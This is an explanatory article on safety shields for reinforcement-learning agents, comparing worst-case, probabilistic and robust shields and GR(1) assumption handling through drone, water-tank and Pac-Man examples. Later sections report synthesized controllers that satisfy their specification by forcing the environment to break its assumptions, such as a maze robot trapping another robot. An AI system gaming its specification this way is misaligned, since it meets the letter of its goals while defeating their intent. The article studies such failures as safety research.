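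Brorholt and colleagues also varied how many steps the estimating shield looks ahead in Gravity, with 100 runs for each setting.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Reward | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Extending the shield's lookahead from 6 to 25 steps more than halves the risk and reduces the reward by a tenth. Extending it from 100 to 200 steps lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points and cuts the remaining reward by 85%. A shield that looks ahead forever and allows no risk is stricter than any in the table.

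Worst-case shields reduce an agent's reward less when they are built from more data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared such shields with ones that treat probabilities estimated from samples as exact. With few samples, the worst-case shields led to low rewards and kept the agent safe far more often than required. With many samples, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The shields that treated estimates as exact often allowed higher rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently fell short of the required level of safety. The tests used only three training runs per setting and 15 episodes per evaluation, so they could not detect slight differences in safety.

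Caution can improve an agent's performance even when data are scarce. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded data, without letting it try actions itself. In the experiments of *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on small datasets with a shield learned safe policies that earned barely more than zero reward. They still outperformed the unshielded agents, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. However, the four test problems favour the shield because every unsafe state in them carries a negative reward, so an agent that avoids unsafe states also avoids losses.

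### When the worst case is cheap

The rewards in Pranger and Könighofer's patrol experiment give a rough estimate of when a worst-case shield increases the expected reward. Suppose the shield makes the agent take a detour of d extra steps, which avoids a probability q of capture. The detour lowers the reward by 0.01·d, while capture lowers it by 2, from 1 to −1. The detour therefore increases the expected reward if 2q is greater than 0.01·d, which for ten extra steps means a capture risk above 5%. If the risk is lower, this detour reduces the expected reward by at most 0.1 per episode.

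The agent therefore loses little from worst-case modelling when a safe detour is short, even if the shield is wrong about the danger. It also loses little when the environment really is hostile. A capable opponent exploits every opening, so q is close to 1 for the blocked actions, and the agent would gain little by taking them.

Worst-case shielding greatly reduces a learning agent's performance when the danger is a rare accident and the safe alternative is long or does not exist. In the wind experiment, q was small for a drone that kept a little distance from the walls, and the alternative was to fly around a whole building. With Yang and Yoshida's cautious shield, the alternative was often not to move at all, so the agents lost the entire reward for reaching their targets.

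## Would modelling the environment by probabilities be less restrictive?

Modelling the environment by probabilities would be less restrictive, often by a wide margin. A probabilistic shield blocks an action only when the estimated risk that it leads to a violation exceeds a threshold, so the shield can permit actions that go wrong one time in a thousand. However, it needs probabilities, which a game-based shield doesn't require. The small risks it permits can also add up over a run, and most of the recent theory addresses this problem.

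### Computing the risk of an action

The computation works backwards from the unsafe states, as in a safety game, but chance takes the opponent's place. Let x(s, h) be the smallest probability of a violation within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. In all other cases, one first computes the risk of each action a,

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

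where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Then x(s, h) is the risk of the least risky action. The shield that Könighofer and colleagues describe permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. The computation takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. The definition assumes that after taking the action, the agent behaves as safely as it can.

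On the earlier grid, the building fills cells 5A to 5D and the drone can fly only north or east. Suppose the wind diverts it with probability 0.05 at every move. With one step left, a drone in 4C that flies north crashes only if the wind diverts it, so its risk is 0.05. With two steps left, a drone in 4B that flies north either crashes at once, with probability 0.05, or reaches 4C, with probability 0.95, and faces the same risk there. Its total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0975. A drone in 3B with two steps left crashes only if the wind diverts it twice, which has probability 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.0025.

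| Cell | Smallest crash risk within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.1426 |
| 4B | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| 4C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3A | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.00725 |
| 3B | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2A | 0 | 0 | 0.000125 |

The other ten cells west of the building have a risk of 0. The six cells in the table are exactly the dangerous cells of the safety game, and each cell's risk becomes positive in the same round in which the game's computation found it. A threshold of zero therefore reproduces the game-based shield.

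With a threshold of 0.01, the drone may take off from 2A, where no game-based shield exists. It may also fly east from 1A, a move that the worst-case shield blocks and that has a risk of about 0.00012. The number of cells with at least one permitted action grows from ten to thirteen. The shield still blocks flying east from 3C, which has a risk of 0.0475.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Two gusts can carry a drone from 2A to 4C, where even the safest action has a risk of 0.05. No action there meets a threshold of 0.01, so the shield needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or permitting only the safest action. Brorholt and colleagues' shield permits every action whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest risk.

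Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, make the comparison with the safest action the rule everywhere. Their shield permits action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and if δ is 0, it blocks nothing. A larger δ thus means a stricter shield, whereas a larger ε means a more permissive one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of actions. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because there are states in which every action carries a large risk, yet one is clearly better than the rest. In 4B, for example, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits flying north, at a risk of 0.0975, and blocks flying east, which ends in a certain crash.

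In states with a risk-free action, the relative threshold blocks every action that carries any risk. From 1A, flying north carries no risk. Any positive δ multiplied by the tiny risk of flying east exceeds zero, so the shield blocks flying east, as the game-based shield does. Heck and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where every benchmark had a policy without risk and the relative shield never permitted a risky choice, whatever the value of δ.

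Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from data, gave the shield a ten-step lookahead and trained the agents for 300 games. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its games and the unshielded agent 4%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the shielded agent won only 7%, against 1% without a shield. With four ghosts, neither agent won a game, although the shielded one scored higher. Several ghosts can encircle the player, and by the time the danger is within ten steps, it may be too late to escape.

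### Why the horizon has to end

A longer horizon would reveal such traps earlier, but an unlimited one can bring the conservatism back, because, as with the water tank, even a tiny risk at every step eventually becomes a certainty. Suppose that every action carries the same probability q of a violation at each step, because a sensor may fail, for example. The risk within h steps is then

1 − (1 − q)ʰ,

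which for q = 0.001 is 2% within 20 steps and 63% within 1,000. A shield with ε = 0.05 permits every action if it looks 51 steps ahead and none if it looks 52 steps ahead. With an unlimited horizon, no threshold below 1 leaves the agent any action, just as in a game whose environment player can break the sensor. The relative shield fails in the opposite way. Since all actions have a risk of 1, they are all equally safe, and it blocks none of them.

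This happens only when the danger never ends. On the grid, the drone passes the building after at most four moves north, so its risk stops growing and an unlimited horizon does no harm. Jansen and colleagues give a second reason for a short horizon, which is that errors in an estimated model accumulate as the shield looks further ahead.

However, a finite horizon restarts at every step. In the sensor example, a shield that allows 5% risk over the next 20 steps never blocks anything, because that risk is always 2%. Still, 63% of 1,000-step runs contain a violation.

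### A risky action that the agent may take once

Könighofer and colleagues use a thought experiment to show the choice this forces on the designer. The probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy meets this requirement if it takes a risky action, B, at most once. Suppose, for illustration, that B fails one time in ten and the alternative, A, never does. The agent has made one move and now proposes B. The designer must decide whether the shield should permit it.

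One answer is to permit B, because the agent can still meet the requirement by choosing A from then on. Könighofer and colleagues adopt this answer, following the game-based shield's principle of permitting any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification. But the same reasoning permits B at every step, and an agent that takes B four times has a violation with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The principle fails here because each new calculation leaves out the risks the agent has already taken. This problem doesn't arise in the game, where no permitted action adds any risk.

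The designer could instead permit B only if the agent has not taken it before. *Permissive policies* give this kind of guarantee. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) defines them as sets of allowed actions such that every strategy that keeps to the sets meets the specification, and presents methods for finding sets that restrict the agent as little as possible. Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of past risks even when the agent was not harmed.

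Risks that a drone has already survived have to count, because the requirement limits the probability of a crash as seen from the start of the run. A drone that has survived B once faces the same risk of 0.1 when it takes B again. But an operator who sends out 1,000 drones can expect to lose 100 of them to the first B and 90 of the remaining 900 to the second, for a total of 190 crashes, almost twice what the requirement allows.

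The third answer is to always forbid B. This works here because A is available, but in other models it can leave the agent with no action even though safe policies exist. Jansen and colleagues consider a shield of this sort, which models the environment by probabilities but rates each action on the assumption that the agent will make the most dangerous choices afterwards. Its limit holds whatever the agent does later, but they warn that the shield may block every action or restrict the agent too much.

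In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) let the agent take risks repeatedly but lower the risk threshold εₜ over time. Their shield permits an action at step t only if the risk of taking it and then switching to a cautious backup policy is below εₜ. They prove that the risk of the whole run stays within ε if the thresholds add up to at most ε and the backup policy is safe enough at the start. The idea is that if the agent takes its last risky action at step t, the backup policy controls everything afterwards, so the remaining risk is below εₜ.

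This works even without a time limit, because an infinite series can have a finite sum. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²). For ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.03 at the first step, 0.0003 at the tenth and 0.000003 at the hundredth, so the shield gradually becomes almost as strict as a game-based one. For runs of known length, one can divide ε evenly among the steps, though they call this approach typically overly conservative. Over 1,000 steps, the threshold would be 0.00005, low enough to forbid the drone's flight east from 1A.

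### No probabilistic shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. They call a shield safe if it turns every policy into one whose probability of a violation, measured from the start, is at most ν, and permissive if it leaves every policy that is already safe unchanged. The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0, but for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield has both.

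The proof for ν = 0.5 uses a single coin toss, which sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose between a safe action and one that certainly causes a violation. A policy that takes the unsafe action on only one side, whether left or right, is safe because its risk is 0.5. A policy that takes it on both sides has a risk of 1.

Suppose the coin has sent the agent left and the agent proposes the bad action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe policy that takes the bad action only on the left. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the bad action on the right to remain safe, and so interferes with the safe policy that takes the bad action only there. The correct choice on the left therefore depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the shield cannot observe in the same run. This problem does not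 occur with ν = 0, because every branch has to be safe by itself.

Two natural shields each give up one of the properties. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches the run did not take, so it permits every safe policy but also some unsafe ones. The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on those branches, so it is safe but blocks many safe policies.

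Heck and colleagues give an example in which the risk of a violation is limited to 0.2. In the first state, action α causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a second state, while action β always leads there. From the second state, the risk is 0.1 if the agent plays as safely as possible and 0.19 if it plays as dangerously as possible. The risk of the whole run is therefore between 0.1 and 0.271. The agent proposes to choose between α and β by flipping a fair coin.

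The optimistic shield starts from the safest value, 0.1, so the agent can add 0.1 to the risk before reaching the limit. The proposed coin toss adds 0.045, so the shield permits it. The pessimistic shield starts from the most dangerous value, 0.271, so the agent must first reduce the risk by 0.071 through safe choices. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it.

In experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical shield, and the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Heck and colleagues therefore looked for what they call saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any further policy. In the coin example, one saturated shield permits the bad action only on the left and another only on the right. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, and none is best for every agent.

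One method approaches a saturated shield by adding permitted choices to the classical shield. It goes through the choices an agent has proposed, for example in a log file, and adds each one if even the worst policy the enlarged shield permits stays within the risk limit. The order matters, because adding a useless choice early can use up allowed risk that a useful choice would need later.

The method can also run while the agent operates, but it must update the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, an agent sent to the left would be allowed the bad action there, and in another episode starting from the same shield, an agent sent to the right would be allowed it on the right. A policy that takes the bad action on both sides would then pass through the shield unchanged.

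The table shows results for a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2 and a greedy agent that maximises its reward without regard to safety. The threshold shield shown is a variant that limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk, instead of their ratio.

| Shield tested by Heck and colleagues | Probability of a violation | Share of the agent's choices that the shield permits |
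|---|---|---|
| No shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on the difference | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, without memory of the past | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield built from a log permits three times as many choices as the classical one and stays within the limit, while the threshold shield has no effect. The last row shows how much memory of the past contributes. But the gain depends on the agent. For an agent that chose at random in the same task, the two shields with memory permitted about 72% of its choices, no more than the classical shield did.

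### Letting the agent declare its risks in advance

The coin example is hard because the shield has no information about the agent's plans for the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making the agent commit to a plan. They add a number q to every state, called the safety level, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. At the start, q equals the limit p for the whole run. Along with each action a, the agent must declare the safety level q′(s′) that it will have in every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the declaration if

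Σ P(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q

and if no declared level is below the smallest violation probability that a policy can achieve from that state.

The first condition means that the average level never rises during a run. The second condition gives every unsafe state a level of 1. The probability of having reached an unsafe state therefore cannot exceed the average level, which is at most p. This bound holds for runs of any length and for any policy the agent learns under the shield, both during and after training.

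In the coin example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. Before the coin falls, it can declare level 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which allows it to take the bad action only on the left. It can also declare the reverse. Every safe policy corresponds to some declaration, so the impossibility result does not apply to this shield. That result concerns shields that see only the agent's past and present choices.

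Under this shield, the agent in the thought experiment can take B once, at any step, and never again. The limit is 0.1 and B fails one time in ten, so taking B uses up the whole level, because 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1. If B failed only 4% of the time, the level would fall from 0.1 to 0.0625 after the first B and to about 0.023 after the second, which is too low for a third. The shield counts past risks only as much as the limit for the whole run requires.

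Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that if the smallest violation probabilities are exact, the best policy under the shield is as good as any policy that respects the limit. In practice, the computed values are slightly too high, but the loss of reward shrinks to zero as they approach the true ones, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The shield causes no other conservatism relative to the model.

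The experiments compared the shield with two common methods that train agents to respect a safety limit but do not block actions. The tasks included a Pac-Man maze with about 100,000 safety-relevant states and two grids where the agent must cross a lava field. The shielded agent stayed within the limits throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward in the four grid worlds. The other two methods mostly learned to respect the limits, but neither earned a good reward in every task. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly in the lava tasks, where it had to find a detour. The added number enlarges the sets of states and actions, which may slow learning further in other tasks.

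### An opponent that chooses the probabilities

Both this shield and those of Heck and colleagues require the exact transition probabilities. A year later, in their work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaced each exact probability distribution with a set of distributions. At each step, an opponent chooses a distribution from the set, and the outcome is drawn from it. The agent again carries a budget and declares its next values, but the average declared budget must not exceed the current one under any distribution in the set.

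The size of the sets determines how adversarial this shield's environment model is. If every set contains a single distribution, the opponent has no choice, and the result is the probabilistic shield of the previous year. If every set contains all distributions over the possible outcomes, the opponent can give the worst outcome a probability of 1. The smallest risk the agent can achieve is then either 0 or 1 in each state, as in a safety game.

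Suppose the engineer knows only that the wind diverts the drone with a probability between 2% and 10%. The smallest risk in 2A is then 0.1³ = 0.001, eight times as high as with a fixed 5% but far below the certainty of a crash in the game. If the drone flies east from 1A, the opponent first picks 2%, so that the drone is more likely to land in the dangerous cell 2A, and then 10% for the three diversions that cause the crash. The risk of the move is 0.98 · 0.001 = 0.00098.

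Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that complies with the shield keeps the risk within the limit, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that, if the abstraction does not merge different histories, then for every policy that keeps the risk within the limit in all these cases, some compliant policy earns at least as much, apart from a small error that vanishes if the risk bounds are exact.

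The sets can come from data. For each transition, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. For example, if an outcome has not occurred in 100 independent trials, its range at 95% confidence is 0 to 3.6%, and after 1,000 trials without it, 0 to 0.37%. If all the ranges in a model with 200 transitions have to be correct at once with 95% confidence, the upper ends rise to 8.6% and 0.9%.

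Modelling the environment by probabilities weakens the proof that a game-based shield cannot permit more actions. That proof relies on an invented environment, M′, in which the water tank's level rises by 2 litres in one of every three seconds with the valve open. A long record without such a rise shows that its probability is far below one third, which rules out M′ with high confidence. The rise remains possible, but a designer who accepts a small risk can use the data to make the shield permit more actions.

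The choice of environment model does not determine whether a shield keeps track of past risks. Brorholt and colleagues also use ranges of probabilities, but their shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and keeps no record of past risks, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run. They consider both a robust shield, which uses the upper end of the range, and an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it. The optimistic shield allows more exploration, but the true risk may be above the limit.

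### What these shields must know

A game-based shield needs only a list of possible outcomes for each action. The table lists what else the other shields need and what their guarantees cover.

| Shield | Additional knowledge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Game-based | None | No violation, ever |
| Absolute or relative threshold, as in Könighofer and colleagues or Jansen and colleagues | Transition probabilities | Limits the risk of each action, but not of the run |
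| Built from logged choices by Heck and colleagues | Transition probabilities and the history of the run | Limits the risk of the run |
| Safety levels, from the 2025 work of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Transition probabilities and the agent's declared levels | Limits the risk of the run |
| Robust, from the 2026 work of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Sets that contain the true probabilities, and the agent's declared budgets | Limits the risk of the run if the sets are right |

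Shield synthesis needs only the probabilities that affect safety. Some methods start without probabilities and estimate the risks during training, so their guarantees depend on the quality of the estimates. *ProSh* (2025), for instance, does not need a known model to attach a risk budget to each state, but its budget rules hold only approximately and only for the expected total of future costs.

All these models also assume that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, or at least stay within fixed sets. Suppose the wind diverts the drone in 5% of moves on average, but gusts come in streaks, so that after one diversion the next move has a 50% chance of being diverted too. A crash from 2A then has a probability of 0.05 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.0125, a hundred times the computed value. The range from 2% to 10% does not cover this case either. The designer could add the last gust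 to the state, but only after noticing the streaks. The game-based shield is unaffected because it doesn't use probabilities.

Probabilities are hardest to justify as a model of other agents. Jansen and colleagues counted how often the ghosts made each move, depending on where the player was relative to them, and transferred the frequencies from small mazes to larger ones. This works as long as the ghosts keep behaving the same way. An attacker who learns how the shield works can choose moves to which the shield's model assigns a low probability.

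A designer can also model some parts of the environment with probabilities and others as adversaries. The Tempest tool of Pranger and Könighofer allows random transitions and hostile players in the same game. The risk of an action is the smallest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve against the worst behaviour of those players. For the drone, the designer can model the wind with measured probabilities and still treat a second drone of unknown intentions as an opponent.

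## How are assumptions written into a shield, and how can they backfire?

Probabilities weaken the environment by making its worst moves rare. An engineer can also keep the environment adversarial but forbid some of its moves. Such a restriction is an environment assumption, and the shield's guarantee holds only while the environment satisfies it. Engineers write assumptions by deleting moves from the abstraction, by writing a specification in which the assumptions imply the guarantees, or by using GR(1), a restricted form of such implications that a computer can solve much faster.

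### Deleting moves

On the drone grid, where a building fills cells 5A to 5D, the wind can divert the drone to the northeast at every move. Suppose a hangar shelters cell 2A, so that a drone flying north from there always reaches 2B. The engineer deletes the arrow from 2A to 3B and recomputes the winning region. The region now includes 2A, because it already included 2B, so the drone can take off from 2A. Since flying east from 1A can only end in 2A or 2B, the new shield also permits that move, which the old shield blocked. Removing some of the environment's replies never shrinks the winning region, because it only takes options away from the player who tries to force the drone out.

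This method can express any restriction that, if broken, is broken at a definite step. These restrictions are safety assumptions, and an automaton can track them the same way it tracks a safety specification. If a restriction depends on the past, the model needs memory, such as the counter that limited the tank's supply failures to 20 seconds in total.

Alshiekh and colleagues keep forbidden environment moves in the game but let the agent win once the environment makes one. The game then enters what they call a paradise state. This rule has the same effect on the winning region as deleting the moves, because the environment gains nothing by playing them. Counting a forbidden move as a loss for the agent would make shields impossible, because the environment could win from any state where it could make such a move.

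### Assumptions that imply guarantees

No deletion can express the assumption that a door opens again and again. The door may be closed at any particular step, so there is no single move to delete. For assumptions like this one, engineers write a specification of the form

assumptions → guarantees

and look for a system that makes it true on every run. The specification is false only on a run where all the assumptions hold and some guarantee fails. Both sides can be formulas of linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing infinite runs. It adds operators such as G ("at every step") and F ("at some step, now or later") to ordinary logic. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recall that synthesis from arbitrary formulas takes doubly exponential time, which discouraged many practitioners from ever trying it.

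The implication's truth also doesn't depend on the order of events. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues illustrate this with two counters. The environment and the system must each increase a counter at every step, but the environment's counter cannot go above 10 and the system's cannot go above 5. The system therefore fails first. The specification is still realizable, because the environment also fails a few steps later, which makes an assumption false and the implication true for the whole run.

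### The GR(1) form and its strict reading

GR(1) stands for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has three parts on each side of the implication:

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF B₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Bₙ)

The initial conditions θₑ and θₛ describe how the environment and the system may start, and the transition rules ρₑ and ρₛ describe which moves each may make next. The rule ρₑ may depend on what the system has done so far, but it restricts only the environment's next move. Initial conditions and transition rules are safety properties. The recurrence conditions A₁ to Aₘ and B₁ to Bₙ are liveness properties, which describe situations that must occur infinitely often. The operator GF expresses this by requiring that, at every step, the situation occurs then or later.

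A lift controller from the same paper illustrates these parts. Initially, no button is pressed. Under the environment's transition rules, a button stays on until the lift reaches its floor and then goes off. The lift starts on the first floor, moves at most one floor at a time, and moves up only if some button is on. The system also has a recurrence condition for each floor: infinitely often, either the button is off or the lift is there. The lift must therefore answer every call, because if it ignored one forever, the button would stay on while the lift stayed away, violating the condition. This argument relies on the assumption that a button cannot go off by itself.

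The number of steps needed to solve such a game grows with m · n and with the square of the number of states. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues used the method on a realistic industrial data bus controller, after earlier work had handled only toy examples.

They also replace the plain implication with a strict reading, in which the order of violations matters:

(θₑ → θₛ) ∧ (θₑ → G((H ρₑ) → ρₛ)) ∧ ((θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (GF B₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Bₙ))

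H means "at every step so far". The middle clause therefore requires the system to follow its transition rules as long as the environment has started correctly and followed its own, even if the environment breaks a rule later. In the counter example, the system runs out of legal moves first, so the specification is unrealizable under the strict reading. With the limits swapped, the environment runs out first, and the specification is realizable under both readings. Every system that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the plain implication, but the reverse is not true.

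The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues follows the strict order too, since the specification can fail only after the environment has contradicted the abstraction.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from GR(1) specifications. One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. If the water is high, the pump must run in the next step, and if there is methane, it must be off in the next step, because running it could cause an explosion. These two guarantees conflict when the water is high and methane is present, so the specification is realizable only under the assumption that the two never occur together. A fixed controller would then run the pump only at high water, while the shield also lets the agent run it at other times if there is no methane, for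 example when electricity is cheap.

### Liveness assumptions and safety guarantees

A household never stops using water for good, so the tank's engineer might add the assumption that somebody draws water infinitely often. The shield will still block opening the valve at 94 litres. The environment can let three seconds pass without demand, so that the level reaches 100, and then have somebody draw water every second. This run satisfies the assumption but violates the specification.

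The same argument shows that the liveness assumption leaves the winning region unchanged for every safety guarantee. From any state outside the original winning region, the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps and then switch to a strategy that satisfies the assumption. The resulting run satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee, so the state is still losing. States inside the region stay winning, because an agent that can stay safe against every environment behaviour can stay safe against those that satisfy the assumption.

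The proof requires that, after any history, the environment can still satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. A similar rule exists in model checking, the automatic verification of finished systems. *Fairness in LTL Model checking*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, states that realizable fairness assumptions, a kind of liveness assumption, are irrelevant for safety properties. In the slides, an assumption is realizable if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. This condition is too weak for a game, because the system could prevent that continuation.

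Suppose a safety device closes the tank's outlet forever after an overflow. Nobody can then draw water again, so every run with an overflow breaks the assumption that somebody draws water infinitely often. The plain implication is therefore true on all such runs, and a shield based on it would let the agent open the valve at 99 litres. The assumption enlarges the winning region only because an overflow makes the assumption false, so the guarantee that the overflow violates no longer has to hold. This cannot happen under the strict reading, whether or not the condition holds, because the clause that governs the system's transition rules does not mention the recurrence assumptions.

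A deadline makes the assumption useful. If somebody draws at least one litre in every three consecutive seconds, the level can rise by at most 6 − 1 = 5 litres while the valve has to stay open, so the shield can permit opening at 94. This is a safety assumption, since three consecutive seconds without demand refute it. The tank whose supply can fail also needs a deadline. The limit of 20 seconds gave it a winning region, but assuming only that the supply always comes back eventually does not, because the supply might come back a second after the tank has run dry.

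Liveness assumptions help when the guarantees include liveness. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem describe robots that have to pass through doors to carry out a mission. Without an assumption about the doors, a robot cannot guarantee that it will carry out the mission, because the environment could keep the doors shut. The assumption that a door is always eventually open lets the robot wait beside it. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, say that the purpose of liveness assumptions in GR(1) is to let the system wait for events that are certain to happen.

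The shields of Georgescu and colleagues prevent unsafe states and also block any action after which the environment could keep the agent from reaching its recurring goals. Which actions they block therefore depends on what the environment is assumed to do. Suppose a robot must return to its charger infinitely often, and a storeroom has a single door. Without an assumption, the environment could shut the door behind the robot forever, so the shield forbids entering the storeroom. Under the assumption that the door always eventually opens, the shield permits it. Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it, so the robot may still never return to the charger.

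Suppose the specification also requires that the battery never run out. The assumption about the door does not help with this safety guarantee, because the door could stay shut until the battery is empty and open a minute later. An engineer who wants the shield to let the robot into the storeroom therefore has to know how long the door can stay shut.

An engineer can easily find an assumption that does not help by removing it and solving the game again. Ehlers and Raman recommend checking whether removing the assumption makes the specification unrealizable, shrinks the winning region, or forces the system to wait more often on the way to a goal. In one of their examples, a robot moves back and forth between two corners of a workspace with two doors. The check shows that no controller produced by GR(1) synthesis would benefit from the assumption that the upper door keeps opening. Either the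 engineer has forgotten the part of the mission that uses that door, or she can drop the assumption.

### When a broken assumption counts as success

An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so a system can satisfy its specification without meeting its guarantees if some assumption fails. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player is injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by working hard for the win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

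In one example, an environment sends requests and a system grants them. The environment is assumed to send infinitely many requests and never to repeat a request before the system has granted it. The system must grant every request in the next step. Suppose the system never grants anything. After the first request, the environment can either repeat the request, which breaks one assumption, or wait forever, which breaks the other. The specification only requires the guarantee to hold when the assumptions do, so this useless system satisfies it on every run.

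Synthesis tools do produce systems that make their own assumptions false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of three columns and two rows in which only the middle column connects the rows. A robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A second robot, which acts as the environment, is assumed to visit the other two corners infinitely often, so it must keep clearing the middle column. The first robot could wait for the second to pass and then go through. The GR(1) tool slugs instead produced a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has gone up, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the second robot does not move at first, the first one stops in the middle column and stays there. In both cases the second robot can no longer reach one of its corners, so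 the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

For each goal, the standard GR(1) algorithm looks for states from which the system can either reach the goal or remain forever in states where one of the conditions A₁ to Aₘ is false. By design, it counts both as winning. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications and found it common for a specification to let the system win by making the assumptions impossible to satisfy.

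To test whether a system can force the environment to break an assumption, Ehlers and Raman add a guarantee that something impossible must happen infinitely often. No system can meet this guarantee, so the system can win only from states where it can force such a violation. In their example, two robots share a workspace, and the second robot may not step onto the first one's cell but must eventually move away when they are next to each other. The test found positions in which the first robot could trap the second. After they changed the assumption so that it also holds whenever the second robot is in the top row, the test found no such positions.

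A shield for a pure safety specification can exploit a gap in its model in the same way. Suppose the abstraction lists no outcome for flying the drone west because nobody recorded what happens. Any outcome of that move then contradicts the abstraction and leads to the paradise state. Under the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield therefore permits flying west from every cell, even into a building. An engineer can rule this out by checking that every action has at least one outcome in every state.

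Assumptions also fail for reasons the system did not cause. Some components have bugs introduced by their programmers, models of physical processes can be wrong, and outside influences cause errors even in perfectly built hardware. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that works correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. The 101st plane violates this assumption, which makes the implication true whatever the system does, so the system may stop serving any plane at all. It would be better to ignore the 101st plane or to respond a little more slowly.

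The paradise state has the same effect on a shield. Suppose the tank contains 50 litres, the valve is open, and a surge in the mains adds 3 litres in one second, when the model allows at most 2. The tank is still safe, because 53 litres is well inside the winning region. But the observation contradicts the abstraction, so the shield has won and permits every action from then on, including opening the valve at 99 litres. The mine pump shield's guarantee also ends as soon as high water and methane occur together. Georgescu and colleagues call the shield's behaviour after that undefined, and their system detects the violation and repairs the specification.

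### Four goals

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues conclude that the implication describes only part of what engineers want, and propose four goals. The first, "Be Correct!", is the implication itself, which requires the system to meet its guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions. "Don't be Lazy!" requires the system to meet the guarantees as well as it can even after an assumption has failed. "Never Give Up!" requires the system to keep trying even when it cannot enforce the guarantees against every behaviour of the environment, because the worst case may not occur. "Cooperate!" requires the system to allow the environment to satisfy the assumptions, and to help it if possible.

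The classical shield achieves only correctness. It is lazy because it stops protecting the tank after a surge. It gives up because synthesis produces no shield when the system starts outside the winning region, even if the danger there is remote. Cooperation matters when the environment contains other robots or people, as in the maze, but not when it is the wind, which has no task the drone could obstruct.

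### What each remedy leaves open

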